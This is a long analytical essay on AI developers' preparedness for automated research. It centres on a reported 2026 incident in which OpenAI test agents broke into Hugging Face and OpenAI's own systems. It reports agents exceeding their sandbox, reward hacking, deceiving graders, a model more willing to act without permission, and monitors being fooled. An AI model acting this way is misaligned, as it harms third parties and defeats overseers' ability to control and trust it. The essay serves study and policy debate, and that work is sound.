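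Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI, whose models carried it out. OpenAI found its agents eight days after the break-in began, and only because they had moved on to OpenAI's own network. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and read 956 stored secrets at OpenAI. OpenAI published a technical report and a blog post on 26 August. It wrote in the report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, and in the blog post that they "should have".

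The test itself made the problem worse. Its 898 tasks included 198 (22%) that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board. Agents stuck on an impossible task kept trying riskier things. Many agents already had the right answer but kept attacking because they wrongly believed that the grader would also check how they had found it.

OpenAI points out that its customers use models under much tighter restrictions. When it later repeated the test with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT, the tendency to attack outside systems fell more than a hundredfold in some cases. That is reassuring about ChatGPT, but much less so about short timelines, because companies run their most capable models internally first.

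The incident was also a fairly easy test of readiness, because the agents wrote down what they were doing, often in plain words, and some wrote that it was wrong. A model that schemed competently would leave far less evidence. METR and Redwood Research investigated the agents' behaviour independently, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to cover only 7 to 13 July. The warnings that OpenAI missed in May and June fell outside that week.

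### Alignment, and having AI do the research

The July agents were badly aligned in a familiar way that researchers call reward hacking. Training rewards results, so a model can learn to get the reward without doing the task. OpenAI found that elaborate cheating had become more common during one of the training runs behind the research model. In one case, an agent copied the hidden program it was supposed to recreate and received full credit, so training strengthened the behaviour.

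OpenAI has since begun to reward models for reporting a broken task or stopping safely, and to train them to distrust instructions from unknown agents. These changes have not yet produced steady improvement. In September the company cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had done worse than its predecessor on alignment tests. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes press reports that Astra was more deceptive about what it had done and more inclined to go ahead without permission. OpenAI's tests caught the problem before release, but a company can't assume that its next model will be at least as well aligned as its last.

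Nobody can say how long it will take to align much more capable models, because nobody knows how to tell when they are aligned. Anthropic's alignment researchers write that people are unlikely to understand the problem well enough in time, and even less likely to know whether they have understood it. For this reason, several companies hope AI will do most of the alignment work.

OpenAI made the best-known promise of this kind in July 2023. It set up a "Superalignment" team to build an AI that could do alignment research at roughly human level, and to use it to solve the core problems of aligning superintelligence within four years. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike said the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

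Even a company that kept such a promise might be giving less than it seems. The 20% was a fixed amount of computing power, based on what OpenAI had in 2023. If OpenAI's total had quadrupled every year, that amount would have been about 0.3% of the total three years later. The four-year period ends in July 2027, and the AI Futures Project now expects a superhuman AI researcher that same year.

The main objection to automated alignment research is that people still have to check it. In Hobbhahn's scenario, AI does a century's worth of human safety research in less than a year. If checking research takes only 1% of the time people would have needed to produce it, checking that century's worth would occupy today's whole field full-time for a year.

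Reviewers could read a sample instead. Suppose AI systems produce 1,000 pieces of work, 20 of which contain sabotage, and people check 50 at random. If reviewers always recognise sabotage, they have about a 64% chance of finding at least one case. If they recognise it one time in five, the chance is about 18%. If the systems sabotage only the few results that matter most, a random sample will probably miss them.

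Anthropic's researchers describe the danger similarly. A company that has reason to think its models would sabotage the research loses the use of its best tools, but if it wrongly trusts those models, they could spoil the research without anyone noticing.

The objection is much weaker where results are easy to verify. An AI that claims to have found a hidden fault in a model can demonstrate the fault, and people can test whether its repair works. That is a good reason to start with known problems. But even a careful trial, such as Anthropic's in August 2026 with ten target failures and 28 human researchers, is limited because somebody had to choose the targets. A developer also needs to find failures that nobody has thought of, and to judge whether a model that behaves well in tests will behave well when it has real power. Such judgments require something close to evaluation design, and METR's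 staff found this autumn that AI-designed evaluations were of no use to them.

One reply to *The Checklist* sets a higher standard for handing the work over to AI. The AI's judgment and motives would have to deserve at least as much trust as those of well-regarded people, and it would have to try its best on questions that are almost impossible to check. After the handover, the writer would want more than three years before anyone had to build much more capable systems to stay competitive. If superintelligence follows within a year of automated research, as some forecasts predict, getting those three years would require a deliberate delay.

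### Security of model weights

RAND's security scale, which Google uses in its framework, has five levels, according to the attackers that each should stop:

| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional criminals looking for an easy target |
| 3 | Organised criminal gangs and most dishonest employees |
| 4 | Most operations by the best state hackers |
| 5 | The operations to which the most capable states give top priority |

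Companies that have described their security in comparable terms have mostly placed it in the lower or middle part of this scale. Google DeepMind's first safety framework, published in 2024, described the company's existing security as standard for the industry, a step below level 3. The standard Anthropic adopted for its strongest models in May 2025 was meant to stop criminals and other non-state attackers, but not the most capable states or sophisticated insiders. OpenAI uses its own scale.

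The July incident suggests that OpenAI, too, was some way from level 4. Agents that were only trying to pass a test gained administrator control of one of its research clusters. A state trying to steal OpenAI's weights would have a clearer aim, more patience and probably insiders. The evidence is indirect, because the cluster supported virtual machines for research, and OpenAI may guard its most valuable weights much more closely.

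Some security work is quick. Within days of finding the agents, OpenAI had cut the sandboxes' outside connections and moved the research model's weights into restricted storage. Higher security levels take longer to reach because they affect how the whole company works. A developer may have to redesign its data centres, replace software and equipment it can't trust, and vet maintenance staff. It also has to let hundreds of researchers use a model without letting any of them steal it. Each new restriction slows those researchers, so a company has a reason to put it off until the threat seems real.

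Hobbhahn thought a company probably couldn't meet all the requirements for level 5 within two or three years. On that estimate, a company that started in December 2026 would be unlikely to finish before the end of 2029. He also warned that the protections a company will need when AI automates its research may not seem urgent until it is too late to build them. A company that expects automated research in 2027 can't reach level 5 in time, so it needs to decide which parts of levels 4 and 5 to build first.

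RAND's levels also describe human attackers, but a developer has to keep its own models from escaping too. OpenAI reorganised its research systems after July with this in mind. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, explains that the company now trains frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models continually try to escape. These measures also help against theft, since it is harder to smuggle weights out of a network that a model can't escape.

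Companies may be able to secure themselves faster by using AI to find their own weaknesses. Hobbhahn suggested giving security staff new models about three months before the public gets them. But the same models make attackers faster, so a company that doesn't improve its security will fall behind.

### Monitoring inside the company

Internal deployment is a company's use of a model for its own work. Companies often monitor this use with another AI that checks what the model writes and does, and alerts staff if something looks wrong. Before July, OpenAI monitored many of its largest training runs and most of its employees' use of coding agents, but not the tests that the attack came from. The company calculates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face.

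Companies can build monitoring faster than they can build strong security. By the end of August, OpenAI required monitoring for all training and testing in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools. A two-week training pause had given staff some of the time they needed to extend it. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used during development. That is a heavy burden for a company short of chips, but a much smaller one than stopping development.

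Even good monitors produce many false alarms. Suppose a company runs ten million agent sessions a month and ten of them involve something dangerous. A monitor that wrongly flags one harmless session in a thousand will raise about 10,000 false alarms a month. Checking them at half an hour each would take 5,000 hours, the full-time work of about 30 people. Staff who see that many false alarms learn to expect alerts to be false. This may partly explain why on-call staff let the test continue in June, although they had already traced that alert to real activity by agents.

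OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. For the most severe alerts, on-call staff are then expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. An hour is quick for a human organisation, but the agents act faster. During the July attack, one agent dropped its doubts about breaking into Hugging Face after another told it to go ahead and gave it six minutes. OpenAI is therefore working on automatic shutdown.

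A developer also has to know where its models are running. On 23 July OpenAI's staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the research model's family, but on 29 July they found another version still in light use. Anthropic had a similar surprise with a different safeguard. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* discloses that one of the company's filters against chemical and biological misuse had a gap for eleven months.

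Monitoring has also prevented trouble. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused employees' access to a model built for very long tasks because the model had failed in ways that earlier tests had missed. OpenAI added a monitor that follows whole sequences of actions, since individually harmless-looking steps may add up to something harmful, and then restored limited access. It published the account on 20 July, the same day it linked its agents to the attack on Hugging Face.

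Other companies' monitors have received less public testing. METR studied the agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. One of its researchers also spent weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving AI. According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, but the monitors would have caught this almost at once if they had also been reading the researcher's notes. METR concluded that the monitors would be very hard for current models to beat, because models plan in writing.

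That conclusion depends on how well the model's written reasoning, known as the chain of thought, reflects its actual reasons for acting, and the two could differ. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic's researchers put hints into questions, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged using them only about a quarter of the time. Training can make this problem worse. If a company punishes a model whenever its reasoning mentions cheating, the model may stop cheating, or it may keep cheating and stop mentioning it. Some new model designs would do more of the reasoning in numbers that people can't read.

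The July records are evidence that the problem was not yet severe. OpenAI found that the agents were very explicit in their reasoning even when they were trying to deceive the grader. But the agents were also reasoning about how OpenAI would grade them, and a model that does this could start to reason about its monitors too. So as models become more capable, clean-looking reasoning will be weaker evidence that a model is safe, though openly bad reasoning will still be a good sign of a problem.

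Hobbhahn was willing to accept models that cost twice as much to run in ordinary use, and up to five times as much where the stakes were high, if their reasoning was readable. One company might struggle to pay that if its competitors didn't. OpenAI has proposed that developers agree on shared safety checks, starting with how well people can monitor a model, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). The proposal does not specify how good the monitoring would have to be or how a company would prove it.

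### Safety cases before large training runs

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Feakins, Habli and Morgan explain in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) that safety-critical industries used safety cases long before AI companies did. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to AI developers, who should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop as well as to release. This puts the burden of proof on the company, because a training run waits until somebody has shown why it should be safe, instead of going ahead unless somebody finds a problem.

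The argument starts with a claim, such as "this training run will not cause serious harm outside the company", and breaks it into parts that people can check. The model may be too weak to cause such harm, it may not be inclined to, the sandbox may contain it, or monitors may catch it in time. Each part needs evidence, and the argument must also cover what would happen if one were false.

Anthropic made a similar promise about misalignment in its 2025 policy, which *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) compares with its competitors' policies. The company said it would write an "affirmative case" that identified the most immediate risks from models with misaligned goals and explained how it had reduced them to an acceptable level. In its August 2026 risk report, it raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", which makes its ratings more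 credible than if it only ever lowered them.

OpenAI went further in late September. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, but describes full safety cases as a goal, since each new level of AI ability brings behaviour that nobody predicted. The guidelines cover alignment training, sandboxes and monitoring. According to 卜's Chinese report on them, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a second employee must write a dissent identifying flaws in the argument, and any of the senior leaders who review the case can veto the run. Training must also stop automatically if nobody responds to a priority alert in time. Mowshowitz doubts that this would be enough, but thinks it would be far better than current practice if OpenAI fully implemented it.

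Safeguards protect better in combination when their failures are unrelated. Suppose the sandbox, the monitors and the model's alignment each fail in one run out of ten. If the failures are unrelated, all three fail together in one run out of a thousand. But a model capable of escaping a sandbox is also more likely to fool a monitor, and a well-aligned model wouldn't have tried to escape. If each of the other two safeguards fails half the time when the sandbox does, all three fail in one run out of forty. Hobbhahn wanted companies to measure these connections between failures by experiment. A safety case that only listed the safeguards would leave them out.

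In July OpenAI was relying mostly on the sandbox. It had not put its reasoning monitors on the tests, it had switched off some of its other protections, and the model's alignment was poor. Anyone who had to write the case down beforehand would probably have noticed how much depended on one safeguard. But the staff who built the sandbox had tested it, so a reviewer could easily have accepted the argument in May. The alert of 27 June would then have mattered more than the written case, because it was evidence that a central claim was false. Under the new guidelines, such a discovery must trigger a plan to pause every affected run.

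OpenAI has already had reason to revisit its claims about containment. In September, a mistake in the new restrictions briefly gave a research model limited internet access, and OpenAI halted frontier training until 1 October (Singh, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*). Three weeks after training resumed, METR and Redwood Research announced that they had found several more vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems.

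## Institutional preparation: who decides, who is told and who checks

A safeguard that raises alerts only helps if someone acts on them. OpenAI's security tool correctly raised an alert on 27 June, but the on-call staff let the cybersecurity test continue, and two weeks later the agents broke into Hugging Face.

A company whose AI did most of its research would face harder decisions and have less time to make them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that such AI could bring a century of technological progress in a few years and force hard-to-reverse decisions in quick succession. If that progress took four years, a question people could once have debated for two years would need an answer in about a month.

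Kokotajlo and Lifland describe what may be the gravest of these decisions. In their scenario, the leading company has trained an AI that does research better than its staff. The company has perhaps a few weeks to decide whether to hand its chips over to the AI. A misaligned AI with those chips could sabotage the design of its far more capable successor. But if the AI is aligned, the company would lose valuable alignment research by waiting, and perhaps America's lead over China.

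Tests may not settle whether an AI is misaligned. Suppose staff put the chance at 20%, and their best test catches 70% of misaligned models and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones. If the AI passes, the chance falls to about 8%. Someone then has to decide whether 8% is low enough. If the company has never discussed that question, it will have to do so while a competitor is only a month behind.

### What Karnofsky and the AI Futures Project advise

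Karnofsky (2023), in *What AI companies can do today to help with the most important century*, made a list of things that companies could start on at once. He now works at Anthropic. His wife already worked there when he wrote the piece, and he disclosed that she had equity in both Anthropic and OpenAI. The list begins with alignment research, strong security and shared safety standards. The other items are about how to run the company:

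- Avoid hype. Flashy demonstrations attract money and careless competitors before the safeguards are ready.
- Choose a legal structure that lets directors put the public first, because shareholders could sue an ordinary corporation for holding back a dangerous but profitable model.
- Work through the hard cases early. When would the company stop training stronger models, and whom would it tell? What would it do with AI that could do most of what people can?
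- Practise on smaller decisions, such as whether to publish a research result or which outside researchers may use a model.
- Warn staff and investors that the company may one day give up profit for safety, and choose people who would accept that.
- State how the company would handle a crisis, usually without making the statement binding.
- Stay successful enough to keep building frontier models.

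Karnofsky also suggests asking, whenever a company presents a decision as a public service, whether it would have done the same just to make money. A company that stops its chatbot from insulting people looks responsible, but its customers wanted that anyway, so the decision is weak evidence of what the company would do if safety were expensive.

Kokotajlo and Lifland, writing in 2025, would most like companies to coordinate with each other and with governments to end the race. Failing that, they advise companies to plan and to be open. They say a company should work out which dangers its models might create, how it would notice them and which risks it refuses to run. It should also decide what evidence of alignment it would need before giving a model enormous computing power or an army of robots. The company can revise the plan later, but it should write one now, while executives don't yet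 know which rules will favour them and there is still time to consult Congress and the public. Later, security might be so tight that the company's engineers couldn't ask outside experts to review the plan.

They also want the company to choose its decision-makers in advance, because an executive whose shares are rising fast has a strong reason not to pause. At a minimum, they say, the company should have to consult a safety officer before a risky deployment. They would prefer the "three lines of defence" that banks use, in which the staff running a project manage its risks, a separate team checks them, and auditors who answer to the board check both.

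The two sets of advice differ on how companies should deal with governments. Karnofsky thought companies should generally not try to get governments to pay more attention to AI. Kokotajlo and Lifland fear that a company will keep officials uninformed until it has a superhuman AI researcher, and then call the president at midnight for help. Karnofsky's advice made more sense in early 2023. Governments are paying attention now, so a company's silence would mostly leave them worse informed.

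### Who can stop a training run

In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and within five days he was back and most of the directors who had voted against him were gone. The board had a clear legal right to dismiss him but could not enforce its decision. A board that wanted to halt a training run in 2027 would also need its staff's cooperation. This makes Karnofsky's advice about preparing employees, published nine months before the dismissal, more important.

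People below board level can usually act faster than the board. Under OpenAI's September guidelines, any senior leader who reviews a safety case can veto the run. If five leaders review each case and each independently objects to one in twenty sound runs, they will hold up about 23% of sound runs. That is tolerable when a mistaken stop delays a run by a few days. So there is a good case for letting many people stop a run and far fewer restart it, provided those few have to hear from whoever objected.

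At some companies, the reach of such a veto is unclear. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, grades the companies twice a year. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026) recommends that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to override the Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviews dangerous capabilities. The institute also found it unclear which body at Google DeepMind, if any, could halt a deployment without the executives' agreement.

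Anthropic set up its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023 to give people with no financial stake in the company a say over its board. The trustees hold a special class of shares that lets them elect a growing number of directors, eventually a majority. They have no direct power over a training run. They can appoint directors who would stop one, but that could easily take longer than the few weeks available. The original terms also let a large enough supermajority of shareholders change the trust without the trustees' consent.

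The OpenAI Foundation has more direct powers. It appoints the company's directors and can replace them. Under terms OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California in 2025, the Foundation's safety committee, which Zico Kolter chairs, can also require safeguards and halt a release. But halting a release would not by itself stop OpenAI from using the model for its own research, where the danger from automated research begins. To restrict that use, the committee would have to interpret its power to require safeguards broadly and act quickly.

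Both companies are public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public benefit. This lowers the risk of a lawsuit over a cautious decision but doesn't require directors to be cautious. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue them for getting the balance wrong, so a hospital that lost its computers to a runaway AI agent could not bring such a case.

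A stock listing adds pressure not to pause, because investors can react to a pause within minutes and many employees own shares whose price might fall. Public investors may also care less about the mission than the early backers did, which matters to the trustees if those investors have enough votes to help change the trust. But a company selling shares must also tell investors the facts that matter to them. Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that it had met its threshold for automated research. OpenAI will face the same duty if it lists in 2027.

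### What governments, the public and staff find out

Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reports that leading companies are developing models that some of their employees consider too powerful ever to release. If companies keep their strongest models internal, outsiders can learn less and less about the frontier from the products they use. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect the gap between internal and public models to widen as companies approach AGI, because companies could use the chips that serve customers to speed up research instead.

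Apollo Research wants the government to receive reports on how much of their AI development companies have automated, according to Mowshowitz's *Being Against Handoverism*. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, wants Congress to require companies to disclose how they manage the risks of automated research and to report incidents. It also recommends giving the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main office for testing advanced AI, at least $84 million a year, which is about a thousandth of what Anthropic raised in its share offering.

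The AI Futures Project went much further in July. Its proposal, described in Axios' *First look* (2026), would force more transparency from AI companies as part of an international slowdown. As *total research transparency would be nice* explains it, everyone could see anything that any AI researcher can see, including training code and the designs of new models, and could run any experiment that a company's researchers can run. If people disliked what someone was doing, they would talk about it and perhaps agree to ban it.

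McCandlish objected that publishing METR's evidence would give competitors a roadmap, and that objection applies fully here. A company that opened its research by itself would speed up its rivals and gain little safety. The proposal makes sense only once everyone has agreed to limits, because openness would then let each party check whether the others were keeping to them. Until then, a company could tell officials in confidence about its capability scores, forecasts and security weaknesses, and give the public its conclusions and a description of what it left out.

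Employees often know about a danger before anyone else, so a company also needs to let them report it. Until May 2024, OpenAI pressed departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after journalists exposed it. The Future of Life Institute rates Meta's written whistleblowing policy reasonably well, but says the company undermines the policy by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. The institute finds no clear channel for whistleblowers at Z.ai, a Chinese developer.

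Companies have a legitimate reason to prevent leaks, since an employee who posted details of a new hacking technique could do a lot of harm. A regulator with secure premises and the expertise to understand a complaint would largely solve this problem. Without such a regulator, an employee whose managers ignore a warning has to choose between keeping quiet and going to a journalist.

### Evaluators inside the companies

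An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor with nearly the same access to a company's staff, data and premises as an employee. In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to having embedded evaluators. Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic has since said it is giving six METR staff "employee-like" access, according to Mother Jones. Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's announcement more cautiously, as allowing at least some form of embedded evaluators.

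Such people can learn things that a benchmark doesn't measure. They can sit in on a decision, ask a junior engineer what happened and notice that staff have started ignoring alerts. But they can't stop a training run, and their main way to exert pressure is to say publicly that something is wrong.

Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to bank examination, but Mother Jones finds it far less independent. A bank can't turn its examiners away, while METR has access because Anthropic's policies allow it. Examiners also report to a regulator that can order the bank to change. METR reports to the public, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that mattered from METR's November assessment.

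METR has tried to limit the pressures on its staff. It takes no money from AI companies, and it said that none of its employees held equity in Anthropic at the time of the assessment. But during the project, Anthropic offered a job to one of the report's co-authors, who declined and disclosed the offer. METR has since changed its policy to require anyone in that position to withdraw. It had also disclosed in May that some of its researchers are socially close to people who work for AI developers.

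The ties are hard to avoid because few people know enough to evaluate a frontier company, and most of them have friends or former colleagues inside one. An evaluator chosen for having no such connections might not know which data to ask for. It would be better to make the access harder to abuse:

- The company should have to give public notice before it withdraws access.
- Evaluators should wait, perhaps for a year, before taking a job at a company they assessed.
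- A second group, or a government office, should read the unredacted report and say whether the hidden evidence supports the conclusions.

The last of these would help most with METR's finding of a doubled pace, which outsiders still can't check.

### Preventing a few people from seizing power

Even an AI that obeyed its owners perfectly could put the public in danger if the wrong people owned it. Anyone who wanted to take over a country used to need soldiers, officials and engineers, who could stop the attempt if enough of them refused to help. AI that did their jobs would refuse only if someone had trained it to. An executive or a small group of staff could also train a model to be secretly loyal to them. If that model then helped to train its successors, they might inherit the loyalty, including those eventually used by armies and ministries.

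*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* includes AI-enabled autocracies among its main challenges, and the AI Futures Project has published an essay titled *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*. Anthropic accepts the danger in principle, because its recommendations for the whole industry include protection against a developer's own chief executive.

Some of the defences are ordinary. A company can require two people to approve any change to a model's training, keep logs that executives can't edit, and have outsiders search new models for hidden loyalties. It can also ensure that nobody, including the chief executive, can privately use a model without its safeguards. Forethought, a research group, recommends on its *Our research* page that governments set principles for their own use of advanced AI, oversee frontier projects more closely and buy AI for critical systems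 from several independent providers. An army that bought all its AI from one company could have the same hidden fault in all its equipment.

These defences conflict with the security measures that protect model weights. If only ten people can use the strongest model, a foreign spy has few targets, but few other people can see what those ten do with it. Secrecy about AGI would make this much worse. A company can reduce the conflict by letting hardly anyone copy the weights while letting many employees, and some officials, see what the model is working on.

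### How outsiders grade the companies

The Future of Life Institute's index, most recently published in July 2026, is the best-known outside rating of how well companies have prepared. Seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, and the institute averaged their grades. The reviewers relied mainly on public documents, which the institute supplemented with a survey. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the survey.

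| Company | Overall | Existential safety | Governance and accountability | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | F | F | D- |

Companies scored lowest on existential safety, which means preventing AI from escaping human control or causing extinction. The Future of Life Institute writes in its summary that no company scored above C-, though the highest grade it lists is a D+. The reviewers gave some credit for research and monitoring but called the efforts "entirely inadequate", partly because detecting a dangerous model does not by itself stop it from acting. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all received a D in the Institute's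 *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), so two of them improved by a third of a grade in the half-year when their models improved fastest.

The reviewers also objected that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause if their models approached certain danger thresholds. Karnofsky had recommended non-binding commitments because nobody could foresee the details. But the events of 2026 illustrate that this flexibility also lets companies drop a promise as the time to keep it approaches.

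Mistral, the French company that ranked last, told Axios that the index penalises developers that release their model weights openly, because their customers can add whatever safety controls they need. It also argued that letting a few companies decide in private what is safe for everyone is itself a risk. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* quotes the reply of Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, that it had contacted Mistral "many, many times". Mistral has a point about concentrated power, but controls added by customers don't stop a criminal from downloading the same weights and running them without controls.

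The institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI risk, and several of the reviewers share its worries. Reviewers who thought superintelligence was a century away would surely have given higher marks for existential safety. But Anthropic and OpenAI can't object to their marks on that ground, because they say superintelligence may be close. The companies' ranking is probably more reliable than their grades. Even so, documents are limited evidence of how a company will behave. OpenAI ranked first for risk assessment on evidence that the institute stopped collecting on 3 June, five and a half weeks before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

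Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for security, measures the models' behaviour instead. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports the results of Gray Swan's first tracker, launched in December. In tests of reward hacking, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 4.1% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%. Gray Swan says it pays for these evaluations itself and controls the findings. But its chief scientist, Kolter, also sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, so somebody else should repeat the test, in which OpenAI's model did best.

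### What the law already requires

California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents to the state within 15 days. They must also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, which most product laws would not cover. The law protects employees who report such dangers, but only if their job includes assessing or managing them. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident.

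The European Union's rules go into more detail about institutions. Companies can comply with its AI Act by following a Code of Practice, which Kokotajlo and Lifland consider a real step forward. Under the code, a developer of the riskiest models must:

- have qualified outsiders evaluate each new frontier model
- give named people responsibility for severe risks, with adequate resources and some independence
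- forecast when its models will reach the next level of risk and share the forecast with European officials
- explain its security measures and report serious incidents within days

The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its revenue or keep its models out of Europe. Kokotajlo and Lifland doubt that this will matter much at the critical moment. A company close to AGI might stop releasing its best models in Europe, and then most of the reports would stop too. They expect some of the habits to survive, because a company that has built a competent safety team and written down its risks has little reason to abandon that work.

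In September, six technology companies signed an accord with President Trump that covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a safety committee on each board, but it has no legal force. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the White House has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire their auditors. An auditor whom the company chooses can be useful, but has a reason not to upset the client.

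Congress has stronger proposals before it. The draft SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies and have them test models before internal use and before release. Two other bills rely on independent verification organisations. But most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed it in March 2027, they would apply from September 2028, more than a year after the AI Futures Project expects a superhuman AI researcher.

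### Handing authority to AI

If the safeguards work and a company builds a superintelligence that does what people want, someone still has to decide what to ask of it and whether people may overrule it when it knows better. Mowshowitz accuses the AI companies of having no plan for this period. In his view, their leaders know that the public doesn't want AI to take charge, have found no better arrangement that would last, and talk vaguely about democracy while hoping a solution will emerge.

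Critics call the willingness to let AI take charge "handoverism". In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) describes an employee of a large AI company who told her that rule by a hopefully benevolent AI was not his preferred outcome, but that he could see no other once superintelligence arrived. He feared it less than everyone dying. Mills reports that some employees at Anthropic have reached a consensus that humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should. They usually compare this to self-driving cars, arguing that people ought to drive less once statistics show that the cars are safer than human drivers.

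This could happen without anyone choosing it. In OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, Dean Ball, now the company's head of strategic futures, imagines a firm whose AI does the research, negotiates the contracts and decides what to invest in. If human managers only slow the firm down, competition will push its owners to remove them. If this happened everywhere, people would lose control of the economy and then probably of politics, without anyone having voted for it. Ball was giving his own views, not OpenAI's.

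Rivals used the reports about Anthropic to set themselves apart from it. Wang wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, and Altman said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Jan Leike, who moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in 2024, has also rejected the idea of handing society over to AI.

Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. In the reply that Mowshowitz reproduces, he compares rule by AI to autocracy, whose defenders have always promised faster and better decisions. He says it would be wrong to give up self-government for efficiency even if they were right. He distinguishes this from letting AI drive a car or design a drug, which he often favours. In February he had told the *New York Times* that people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". But he has also said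 that people should stay in charge of many things even if they make worse decisions.

In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Williams (2026) thinks it is reasonable to infer that Amodei supports a handover, based on his essays and on more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. Mowshowitz, who reads Amodei critically, finds the denial consistent with all of Amodei's other public statements.

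Amodei's distinction is sound but limited, because Ball's argument is about the combined effect of handing many tasks to AI. A finance minister might let AI forecast tax revenue, then draft the budget, then answer parliament's questions about it. Each step could improve the work, but by the end the minister might still sign the budget without being able to tell whether it was good. Amodei says there are no easy answers about where to stop, and leaves some of the decisions to society and some to governments.

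People at OpenAI have offered a little more detail. Altman and Brockman called on 30 November for standards that would keep people in control. OpenAI researcher Boaz Barak wants to use trustworthy AI to monitor other AI and to keep misaligned systems too weak to endanger the world. According to Mowshowitz, Barak admits that the present path would fail and that his own plan would require a limit on the speed of progress, which he doesn't know how to set or enforce. Another OpenAI employee, who writes as "roon", said it is easy to oppose a handover to AI in principle, but organisations have prospered by handing more of their operations to AI.

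None of these answers specifies which decisions people would keep, who would make them, or how a country or company that kept them would avoid losing to one that didn't. Mowshowitz concludes that it would be "kind of insane" to keep trying to build a superintelligence if nobody has a good plan even for one that is on our side.

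## Whether a developer should slow down or stop

If nobody has a good plan for superintelligence, a developer can build it more slowly, or not build it. A company that believes in short timelines has four main courses:

| Course | Argument for it | Weakest premise |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on while preparing | A careful company at the frontier makes the outcome safer than it would be without that company | The company doesn't speed up the race by more than its care is worth |
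| Pace (limit how fast capabilities advance, short of a full halt) | Safety work has fallen behind and needs time to catch up | The time gained will be long enough, and researchers will know how to use it |
| Pause alone | A company shouldn't build what it can't make safe | Stopping would reduce the danger, not just hand the lead to a competitor |
| Pause together | If everybody stops, nobody gains by being careless | Everybody would agree, and could tell whether the others had really stopped |

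Companies can combine these approaches. Anthropic is mostly continuing development while pacing itself a little, and it wants laws that would require every frontier developer to pace its development.

### The case for staying at the frontier

Anthropic's founders thought from early on that they couldn't lead on safety through theory alone. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* describes a 2023 project to train a version of Claude to deceive its users and then test whether ordinary safety training removed the deception. Such experiments are of little use if the model is too weak to deceive anyone, so Anthropic wanted models near the cutting edge.

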